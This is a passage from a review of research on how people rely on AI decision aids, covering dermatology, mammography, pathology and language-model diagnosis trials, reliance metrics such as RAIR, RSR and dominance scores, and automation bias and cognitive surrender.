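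The counts also test the assumptions behind the formula. Wrong advice accounts for 17 of the 23 lost answers, so in the other six cases the physician must have abandoned a correct answer that CORA also gave. That is about 1% of the cases in which both were right. No physician found the correct answer when both the physician and CORA had been wrong. The formula predicts 614 correct final answers, and the physicians gave 608.

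The averages do not show the large difference between cases where the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer and cases where she thought none did.

| | At least one supporting citation | No supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| RSR | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 cases without apparent support. Chanda and colleagues call this "grounding miscalibration" and suspect it is caused by cited passages that discuss the right disease or drug but do not establish the answer.

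The finding about RSR is based on only 48 decisions, and the confidence intervals are wide (17% to 53% with apparent support, 79% to 100% without). The researchers did not vary the citations. Physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated the cited passages more favorably because they already found the answer convincing. No group answered twice without CORA, so it is unclear how much of the 11.8-point gain came from reconsidering the question. The questions were written exercises that did not affect anyone's treatment.

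### When deferring is justified

The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%). The physicians would have scored almost five percentage points higher if they had copied all its answers. By departing from CORA, they got 67 cases wrong in which it had offered or confirmed the correct answer, and got 31 right in which it was wrong.

The main difficulty in treating reliance as a sign of harm is that always following a system can be the right choice. Schemmer and colleagues concede that if a system's errors have no pattern that a person could detect, she should always follow it when it is more accurate than she is on average and never when it is less accurate. They cite an earlier discussion of automation that is right 99% of the time and a person who is right 50% of the time. She can do better by judging case by case only when the errors have a recognisable pattern.

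The same holds for numerical estimates. If the person's errors and the system's are independent and neither tends to err high or low, the weight of advice that minimizes expected squared error is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. When the person's variance is three times the system's, the best weight is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The auditor who moved from 40 to 70 may therefore have been dominated by the software, or she may have given its estimate the best weight.

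High reliance alone therefore does not show that dominance is harmful. A person is justified in deferring if they have good grounds to think the system is more likely than they are to be right about this kind of case, and no usable sign that it is wrong about this one. Even then, the system may have primary control of the decision. But a doctor who decided to follow a system after studying its record, and who would stop if the record got worse, seems to have kept control, because she chose the policy. This argument is less convincing for staff whose employer chose the system and who have never seen its error rate.

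A single record of decisions will not distinguish these people, since both follow the advice. Their decisions should differ when the system gets worse, which is one reason researchers deliberately add errors to the advice.

Chanda's study shows how hard it can be to judge when to follow AI advice. Among disagreements in which one side was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 when the physician saw a supporting citation and in 50 of 75 when she saw none. Physicians who followed apparent support were usually correct, but doing so also caused most of the damage from wrong advice. When they saw no support, they rejected 92% of CORA's wrong answers but also 33 correct ones. On these figures, physicians would have done better to follow CORA even without a supporting citation, although they couldn't have known that at the time.

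### Benchmarks from decision theory

Appropriate reliance on AI is usually defined as following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think this definition fails to separate two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. The definition also leads to contradictions. A human-AI team that scores below the AI alone seems to rely on it too little, yet researchers often find that most of the team's loss comes from accepting wrong advice.

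They define the reliance level as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer, given that her own was different. They then compare her score with those of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person.
- The benchmark is the best expected score from choosing case by case, with all the information available.
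- The constrained benchmark is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but in the best-chosen cases.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, or the points lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score, or the points lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark, which is 10 points for each system in the worked example. The table gives both losses in points and assumes that each question has two options, so the person and the AI agree whenever both are wrong.

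| | More accurate AI | Less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82 | 70 |
| Benchmark | 92 | 80 |
| Disagreements in which the person follows the AI | 63% | 61% |
| Disagreements in which the ideal decision-maker does | 69% | 29% |
| Constrained benchmark | 90.3 | 68.5 |
| Person's score | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| Reliance loss | 1.7 | 11.5 |
| Discrimination loss | 12.0 | 7.0 |

The person follows both systems about equally often. She follows the better one slightly too rarely, and almost all of her loss with it comes from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. She follows the worse one more than twice as often as she should, which accounts for most of her loss with it. Only her reliance on the worse system looks like harmful dominance, although her RAIR and RSR are identical for both.

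The verdict depends on what she could have known. The table assumes an ideal decision-maker who can always tell which side is right. If the cases gave her no way to tell, her best policy would be to follow the better system every time, and a reliance level of 63% would be far too low.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed it more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, and the original researchers had suspected that this over-reliance was why explanations did not help. But following the AI too often lowered their performance very little, and most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants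 that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgments. Such an experiment can hardly show people improving on the AI, however they use its advice.

The main analysis treats the outcome of every case as knowable, which makes the benchmark generous. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious method supported the same conclusions. Campagner and colleagues object that the framework ignores cases where people reject wrong advice. This is a fair criticism of the reliance level alone, but the discrimination loss includes those cases.

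### Scores for dominance itself

Cabitza and colleagues tried to measure dominance directly, and Campagner and colleagues, an overlapping team, have since developed the approach. Their "dominance strength" is the number of times people changed their answer after seeing the advice, divided by the number of recommendations. "Dominance orientation" is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by all changes, and ranges from −1 to +1. For the physicians who used CORA, dominance strength was 0.18 (133 changes in 736 recommendations) and orientation was 0.65, counting only changes between right and wrong answers.

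Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians agreed with the AI in up to 81% of cases, but agreement did not reliably show how much the AI had influenced them. In the study of MRI scans, the odds of wrongly keeping a first answer were about seven times the odds of correcting it with the AI's help. The AI's influence was greatest for X-rays, where a chance-corrected measure of agreement between clinicians and the AI rose by 0.27 after the clinicians saw its advice.

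A low dominance strength can also mislead. If the person and the system usually agree from the start, the system's output can change few decisions, even if the person would follow it whenever they disagreed. Dividing by the number of initial disagreements avoids this problem. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) does this with its "switch fraction" and also restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to disagreements.

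Asking people to answer before they see AI advice may itself change how they treat that advice. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave doctors 82 difficult endocrinology cases and a diagnostic system called PULSE. Five junior specialists made a diagnosis before seeing the system's, then corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their errors. Three others had its output from the start.

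The first group's final diagnoses correlated more strongly with the system's than the other group's did (0.72 to 0.88 against 0.29 to 0.60), although one might expect the first group to be more independent. Accuracy was similar. The groups were tiny and contained different people, and doctors can match a system's results without being influenced by it. Still, influence measured in a two-answer experiment may differ from influence in a clinic where the advice is on the screen from the beginning.

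No agreed threshold marks where reliance becomes dominance. A weight of advice above 0.5 might fit the words "primary control", although the best weight can be well above that. Chanda and colleagues associate automation bias with a high RAIR and an RSR close to zero, which leaves a wide range in between. Raees and Papangelis found that only two of the 22 papers they reviewed approached reliance as dominance, and that researchers had not agreed on common measures. Twenty of the papers used novices, and most of the tasks had a single correct answer. RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated when someone asks a language model to draft a strategy or weigh up a job offer, because there is no single correct answer to score against.

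## How users come to follow wrong advice and miss what the system misses

The dermatologists in Chanda's study gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. Sutton and colleagues complain that researchers used to call such behaviour over-reliance without explaining it, and they devote much of TTD2 to explaining its causes. Their explanation starts with novices and covers both commission errors (following wrong advice) and omission errors (missing what the system misses).

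### How a novice stops checking

Suppose a junior auditor has to find weaknesses in how a client pays its suppliers. Her firm's software lists thirty controls, such as a manager's approval of every new supplier, and she marks each one as present or absent. The client's real weakness, which the list does not include, is that one employee can both add a supplier and pay it.

Sutton and colleagues expect an auditor using the software to put more effort into completing its steps than into judging the client. She looks for documents to attach, fills in every field and clears the warnings, and eventually starts to assume that the audit is complete when the form is.

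Because her attention is on the form, she checks less. If the software flagged real problems in her last ten files, she may come to assume that a file without flags has no problems. Sutton and colleagues draw on Parasuraman and Manzey's work on complacency, which occurs mainly when people monitor an automated system while busy with other tasks. A restrictive system may add to this complacency, because the software behaves the same way every time and users mistake consistency for accuracy.

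Over many files, the junior also learns where to find guidance in the software, but not what it says. Psychologists use the term "transactive memory system" for a group whose members each remember some things and know whom to ask about the rest. This works among colleagues because everyone contributes knowledge. Sutton and colleagues argue that people who look everything up stop contributing, so the junior has little knowledge of her own to check the software's advice against. Citing Ward (2013), they add that people tend to settle on the first information they find and avoid searching for anything that might contradict it.

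Easy access to information also leads users to overrate what they know. Sutton and colleagues report that, in research by Fisher and colleagues (2015), people who searched the internet believed they knew what they had only seen, and the faster they found it, the more confident they became. This confidence spread to related tasks. Sutton and colleagues expect the same effect from office software that gives quick access to standards, policies and templates, and they cite a study by Dowling and Leech in which junior auditors were overconfident.

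Finally, the software affects which knowledge she uses. Surface knowledge is about the features of a particular case, such as a missing signature on a form. Deep knowledge is about how the parts of a system fit together, for example that anyone who controls both the supplier list and the payments can pay themselves. A screen that deals with one control at a time calls for surface knowledge, but she needs deep knowledge to see the client's weakness, which lies in a combination of two powers that each look normal.

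These mechanisms can operate separately and can be tested in different ways. If operating the software keeps the junior from thinking, she should do better once the software fills in the form by itself. If she has become complacent, she should do better after seeing the software fail. Neither change should help much if she lacks the knowledge to recognise the weakness. TTD2 does not specify how much each mechanism contributes.

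### Memory, search engines and the brain

The argument about transactive memory draws on a 2011 article in *Science* by Sparrow and colleagues about the "Google effect". Sutton and colleagues describe this effect as people remembering where to find information instead of storing it themselves. They also make the much stronger claim that humans are losing the ability to store information in long-term memory, and that the part of the brain used for memory is physically shrinking while the part used for finding information becomes more active. They attribute this claim to Sparrow and colleagues too, and cite a 2015 paper by Loh and Kanai for similar changes in young professionals who grew up with the internet.

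This is the weakest part of the explanation. People may remember less of what they expect to look up again without any change in their capacity to remember. Someone who stops memorising phone numbers, for example, could still learn one if she had to. To show that search engines cause physical shrinkage, researchers would need to scan the same people's brains over time and rule out other causes, and Sutton and colleagues describe no such evidence. Comparing generations would not be enough, because people who grew up with the internet differ from their elders in many other ways.

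Even a well-supported finding about search engines might not apply to decision aids. Someone who searches for a fact usually wants only that fact, whereas an auditor has to combine the facts of a case into a judgment and defend it.

Most of their account of novices holds even without the claim about the brain. A junior auditor can put her effort into the form, check too little and overestimate her knowledge even if her memory works as well as her predecessors' did.

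### Checklists, tax prompts and abandoned answers

The early evidence comes from older, rule-based decision aids. An experiment by Seow (2011), as summarized by Sutton and colleagues, comes closest to the junior auditor's situation. Novices assessed a company's internal controls with one of two systems. One system made them state whether each control on a list was present or absent. The other showed a similar list but let them write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Users of the more restrictive system were much more likely to miss weaknesses that it did not cover.

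Both groups saw a similar list, so the difference probably came from how they had to respond to it. People given yes-or-no questions may reasonably conclude that answering them is the whole task. Some may have noticed other weaknesses without thinking it their job to report them, so the restrictive system did not necessarily make them think less.

Two 2002 studies of tax software, one by Masselli and colleagues and the other by Noga and Arnold, deal with the opposite problem, overreacting to what the system displays. Novices made harmful decisions in response to certain prompts, while more experienced people took the prompts into account without overreacting. Even an accurate warning that a deduction might attract the tax authority's attention may lead a novice who cannot judge the size of the risk to give up a deduction her client is entitled to.

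Goddard's physicians abandoned a correct answer in 5.2% of cases, but this figure is hard to interpret because the total includes cases in which the aid was right and cases in which the physician was wrong from the start. Suppose the aid was wrong in a quarter of cases and the physicians, working alone, were right in half of those. They could then have lost a correct answer to wrong advice in only 12.5% of all cases, and 5.2% would mean that they lost about four in ten of those answers. Sutton and colleagues also don't report how many wrong answers the aid corrected, so we can't tell from their figure whether the physicians did better or worse overall with the aid.

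### Radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

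| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well with correct suggestions, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. This fits proposition 5, that less expert users are at greater risk. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

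But even the very experienced radiologists scored 37 points lower with wrong suggestions. They presumably had the deep knowledge that the novice in TTD2 lacks, and they only had to accept or reject a suggested category, not complete a long form. The mechanisms that Sutton and colleagues propose for novices can therefore explain at most part of the effect.

The table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so wrong advice may not account for the whole drop. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended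 on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be swayed at every level of experience, but a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

When an AI system misses a cancer, the radiologist sees no suggestion that she could question. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, interpreted them again with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately chose many images on which the AI had failed, including 14 with cancers it had missed and 14 cancer-free images it had marked.

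On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

False marks had no such effect. On the cancer-free images that the AI had marked, median specificity (the share that readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone. Only two did so with AI, even though the system had placed three marks on the image. The marks' low suspicion scores, 10% to 35%, may have reassured readers.

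The readers may instead have become more reluctant to call women back for further tests, which would explain why they both missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. Everyone read the images without AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading.

Eye tracking only slightly helped explain why detection fell. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of about 6%. A change this small in where or how often readers looked can hardly explain the large drop in detection by itself. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. In that case, telling them to search the whole image would not be enough.

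AI can also direct attention in helpful ways. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an eye-tracking study of 12 breast screening radiologists, found that AI improved cancer detection and helped the radiologists focus more on suspicious areas, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). AI marks draw the eye to cancers the system has found, but radiologists may look less at a cancer it has missed because that area is unmarked.

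A Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women gives a better idea of the net effect in practice. If AI had led readers to overlook many cancers, more women should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with standard reading by two people. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not rule out a small increase, but it shows nothing like the drop in the eye-tracking experiment.

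### Trained physicians and a flawed language model

Radiologists have the image itself as some independent evidence against a bad suggestion. A language model can also supply an argument for its answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

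Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources or recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, graded the reasoning.

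The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. They also named the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, but the second group's advice was flawed in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in correct leading diagnoses on the flawed cases was about 29 percentage points.

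Consulting the model was optional for these physicians, and their training had warned them about its weaknesses, so the result is more worrying than it would be for users who had never heard that AI makes mistakes. However, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the effect. Both groups also had access to AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

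### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included people who worked without AI. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. Someone who surrenders hands over the judgment itself rather than one step of her reasoning, as she would with a calculator.

Their experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For instance, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people's first thought is that the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents.

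The first experiment had 359 participants. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants without AI answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

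Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people often reach the same wrong answers unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. It implies that wrong advice led people to miss roughly three in ten of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right. This average includes puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

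The experiment also directly tests TTD2's claim about inflated confidence. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Some of this increase was justified. If right and wrong advice had been equally common, people with the chatbot would have answered about 51% of the puzzles correctly, five points more than people working alone. But their confidence was almost twelve points higher, and it was not significantly lower among those who happened to receive more wrong advice.

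Whether people really surrendered is less certain, because Shaw and Nave measured people's answers but not how carefully they checked the chatbot's. Someone who reads the chatbot's explanation carefully and finds it convincing gives the same answer as someone who copies it without thinking. Participants also rejected wrong answers more often than right ones (20.2% against 7.3%), so at least some of them were checking. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. These are correlations, but they suggest that both willingness and ability to check matter.

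In a second experiment, with 485 participants, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the chatbot, and Sutton and colleagues list it among the conditions that make shallow decisions worse. Time pressure lowered accuracy, but people under pressure followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as the others did (72.3% against 74.6%). In a third experiment, people earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right, but wrong advice still reduced their accuracy.

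Shaw and Nave's results are hard to explain by the burden of operating a system or by restrictive screens, because a chat window takes little effort to use and does not force users through fixed steps. The participants also had no time to become complacent over months of good performance. The results fit better with the simpler explanation that people accept a plausible answer because checking it would take about as much work as solving the problem.

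### The same advice from a human expert

People also accept bad advice from each other. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent under both labels.

This is evidence against the view that only machine advice causes these errors. Physicians who are unsure of a case may defer to any adviser who seems competent, and researchers who tested only AI advice would call this automation bias. How the advice is labelled can still matter in other circumstances. In Peecher's study, auditors gave less weight to advice that relied more on AI, but only after they had written about their own weakest skills.

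Even if a model and a colleague influence a single decision equally, the model's errors can do more harm across a profession because a widely used model can repeat the same error to thousands of users, while a colleague misleads only the people she advises. If a doctor who has used the model asks a colleague for a second opinion, and the colleague consults the same model, the two opinions are not independent.

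### Twelve harmful adoptions in 5,264 readings

A recent trial in pathology appears to contradict the results from mammography. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, asked four senior and four junior pathologists to assess 658 cases with and without an AI system, at least four weeks apart. Across 5,264 pairs of readings, accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it, and the median time per diagnosis fell by 18.3% with AI.

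The AI was wrong in 120 of the readings. In 12 of these, a pathologist who had been right without AI adopted its wrong answer. That is 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong, but the rate would differ if other readings were used as the denominator.

| Readings counted | Number | Share in which a pathologist gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| All readings | 5,264 | 0.2% |
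| AI wrong | 120 | 10% |
| AI wrong, pathologist right without it | At most 39 | At least 31% |

The number in the last row follows from two other counts. The pathologists gave the AI's wrong answer in 93 of the 120 readings, and in 81 of those 93 they had also been wrong without AI. They could therefore have been right without AI in at most the other 39 readings.

A hospital can use the 0.2% to estimate how often the system will spoil a diagnosis. The last row, which corresponds to the cases that RSR covers, measures how well pathologists resist bad advice. By that measure, they did not clearly do better than the dermatologists who used CORA, who gave up 35% of their answers in such cases. The estimate is rough because all eight pathologists saw the same cases, so the 120 wrong readings come from only about 15 cases, and because some pathologists may have changed their minds between rounds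 for reasons unrelated to the AI.

As with CORA, users made far more errors by departing from correct advice than by following wrong advice. The AI was right in 97.7% of readings, six percentage points more than the pathologists who used it, so over 300 of their wrong answers with AI must have come when the AI was right.

The average harm from wrong advice is the share of advice that is wrong multiplied by the loss from each wrong piece. Inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment scored 59.9 points lower when a suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, their average was 18 points lower than it would have been with a system that is always right. At the pathology system's error rate of 2.3%, the same susceptibility would lower the average by 1.4 points.

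This calculation assumes that people treat a wrong suggestion the same way however rare it is. TTD2 predicts that people will check suggestions less as the system improves. If so, a tenfold reduction in errors would reduce the harm by less than a factor of ten, because users would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Dratsch's experiment could not test this, since every radiologist saw the same ten correct suggestions at the start and the same proportion of wrong ones afterwards.

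The table also leaves out the 81 readings in which the pathologist was wrong both with and without the AI. In these readings, the AI may have given the pathologist less reason to doubt the wrong answer. AI assistance raised the pathologists' confidence by 9.0% overall. A pathologist who is unsure of a difficult slide might ask a colleague to look at it, and she is less likely to do so if the AI's output matches her mistake.

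## When expert and system decide better together, and when they do not

CORA and the lung pathology system led their users into some errors, but the users still decided better with the systems than without them. Arnold and Sutton expected such a benefit when the user's expertise matches the system's, in which case more reliance goes with better decisions (proposition 6).

A person and a system together can decide better than the person alone, or better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. Proposition 6 could mean either. The difference matters a great deal for language models, though it hardly mattered for expert systems, which at best equalled the specialists they copied.

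### The electronic colleague

Arnold and Sutton based proposition 6 on the way two human experts consult each other. Each offers information and an opinion, listens to the other's response and may change her mind. An "electronic colleague" is a system designed to work with its user in this way. Control of the decision moves between system and user, but the user always keeps some of it. In support, Sutton and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Trotman and colleagues, which found that pairs make better decisions than individuals. They also cite work by Hale and Kasper (1989) on the harm that follows when either the computer or the human dominates.

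An expert and a system can decide better together when each has information the other lacks. Suppose an insolvency specialist has to judge whether a struggling retailer can survive. The system predicts failure and shows that its forecast depends mainly on the rent. She knows the landlord agreed last week to halve the rent, so she enters the new figure and the forecast improves. The system's revised report also lists a bank loan due in March, which she had overlooked.

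If she had accepted the first forecast, the calculation would have left out the new rent. In the theory, the benefit therefore depends on the expert staying engaged. Under TTD2, a more collaborative design should also make experts engage with the system and rely on it more, and this reliance should improve their decisions.

### One insolvency system, opposite effects

The most direct support comes from two experiments led by Arnold. In the first, published in 2004, partners, directors and managers worked on an insolvency case with an intelligent system. According to Sutton and colleagues' summary, the experts used the system's advice to reduce their usual biases, while novices overreacted to the system and became more biased.

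Propositions 5 and 6 together predict this pattern. Differences in system quality cannot explain it, because both groups used the same system. But a less biased decision is not necessarily correct, so the experiment only indirectly supports the prediction about decision quality.

In their second experiment, published in 2006, Arnold and colleagues added two kinds of explanation. One explained what the system was doing as it combined the information, and the other gave the logic behind its recommendation. Experts relied more on the system when they had these explanations. This fits the theory's account of congruence, but the result concerns reliance, not the quality of decisions. Explanations can also raise reliance on bad advice, as the dermatologists' response to CORA's citations suggests.

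Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are few and that recent results for proposition 6 have been "more questionable". They attribute these results to systems that were not designed for collaboration. That may be right, but unless researchers agree beforehand on what counts as a collaborative system, anyone can blame a failure on the design, which makes the proposition hard to refute.

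### Finding cancers and polyps

The strongest evidence that experts benefit from AI comes from detection tasks, in which a system points out something on an image and a specialist decides what it is. The Swedish trial that found no rise in cancers between screening rounds is called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). It randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two people read each mammogram. Sánchez reports the results for 105,934 women:

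| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI support raised cancer detection by about 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The rate of cancers between screening rounds was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse by more than a preset margin. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference in detection, 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support against 5.1 without, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

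The fall in workload in MASAI implies that AI replaced many second human readings, so the trial tested a new division of labour as well as a new source of advice. It did not compare the same radiologists with and without AI. It measured neither breast cancer deaths nor overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Some of the additional cancers may be of this kind.

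In colonoscopy, software marks possible polyps on the live video while the doctor examines the bowel. Researchers judge the software by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which the software raised this rate. Repici and colleagues found a rise from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients, and Wang and colleagues found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058 patients. The gain in Repici's trial came mainly from adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

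These systems mark a spot or give a score, but they don't exchange reasons with the user as an electronic colleague would. Their success suggests that experts can benefit without the dialogue that Arnold and Sutton had in mind, at least when advice is easy to check. A doctor who sees a marker on the screen can look at that part of the bowel at once and dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds. The software also keeps searching when her attention slips, so it marks some growths she would have missed. She still judges each growth herself, although she may overlook those it fails to mark.

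### Physicians with a language model

Open-ended diagnosis has no comparable check, so a physician who doubts a model's suggestion has to work through the case again, which is the task she wanted help with.

In a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians diagnosed written cases using conventional resources such as medical databases, and some also had GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% for their reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez infers that AI has not yet been shown to improve open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but other randomised trials have found improvements.

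In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025; final version 2026) reported a trial that used the same cases and scoring scheme. They suspected that physicians had gained so little because the chatbot they received was a general one with no instructions for working together. They therefore set up a version of GPT-4 as something close to an electronic colleague, which made its own assessment, compared it with the physician's, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised both.

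The 70 physicians worked in one of two ways. In the AI-first group, they pasted the case into the system and saw its diagnoses before giving their own. In the AI-second group, they answered alone, pasted in the case and their answers, and then kept or revised those answers.

| | Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
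| AI alone | 92% | 87% |
| Participants new to generative AI | 32% | 8% |

The overall scores of the two AI groups did not differ significantly, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient's care. In the AI-second group, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physician saw the system's output. The physicians with AI did not score higher than the AI alone, whose average is reported as 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract.

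The improvement over Goh's trial may not be due to the collaborative design. Everett and colleagues had no group that used an ordinary chatbot, and their participants had more experience with such tools than Goh's did. Their procedure also required everyone to paste in the whole case, so every participant received a full answer from the model, whereas physicians in Goh's trial had to decide for themselves what to ask.

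The transcripts give another reason for doubt. A third of the AI-second physicians never wrote to the system beyond the required input, yet all of them changed some answers. They seem to have benefited from reading a good second opinion without discussing it.

Two other randomised trials found gains for assisted physicians. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues on patient management, which means deciding what to do for a patient rather than diagnosing her. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform the model alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that assists physicians during the consultation. Physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 105 of 140 consultations (75%)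 with the system, compared with 78 of 120 (65%) without it.

### Good advice that physicians left out

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues presented a test of medical advice based on questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. They later added a randomised trial, held in April 2026, with 101 generalists, about a third of whom had practised for five years or less. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any tool they liked. Plans scored higher if they included the actions specialists considered appropriate and left out harmful ones, and serious errors counted more.

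Physicians did better with access to AI but still scored below the leading models working alone. The chat records show that they often left out appropriate actions GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, including the bad ones, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the model as they had used it.

Each side had therefore thought of things that the other missed. The physicians could have achieved complementarity by combining the two sets of ideas, but they were too selective about the system's suggestions. They relied on the system too little, whereas someone worried about dominance would look for over-reliance.

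The scoring may exaggerate the problem. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if a plan implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions were about counselling and follow-up. A busy physician may leave these out because she takes them for granted, although the instructions asked for a complete plan. Models tend to write everything down, which raises their scores under this kind of grading.

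When physicians used the model, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not produce higher-scoring plans either. Physicians may have asked more about the cases they found hardest, which would hide a benefit. Still, neither this trial nor Everett's gives much support to the idea that the partnership works because of back-and-forth discussion.

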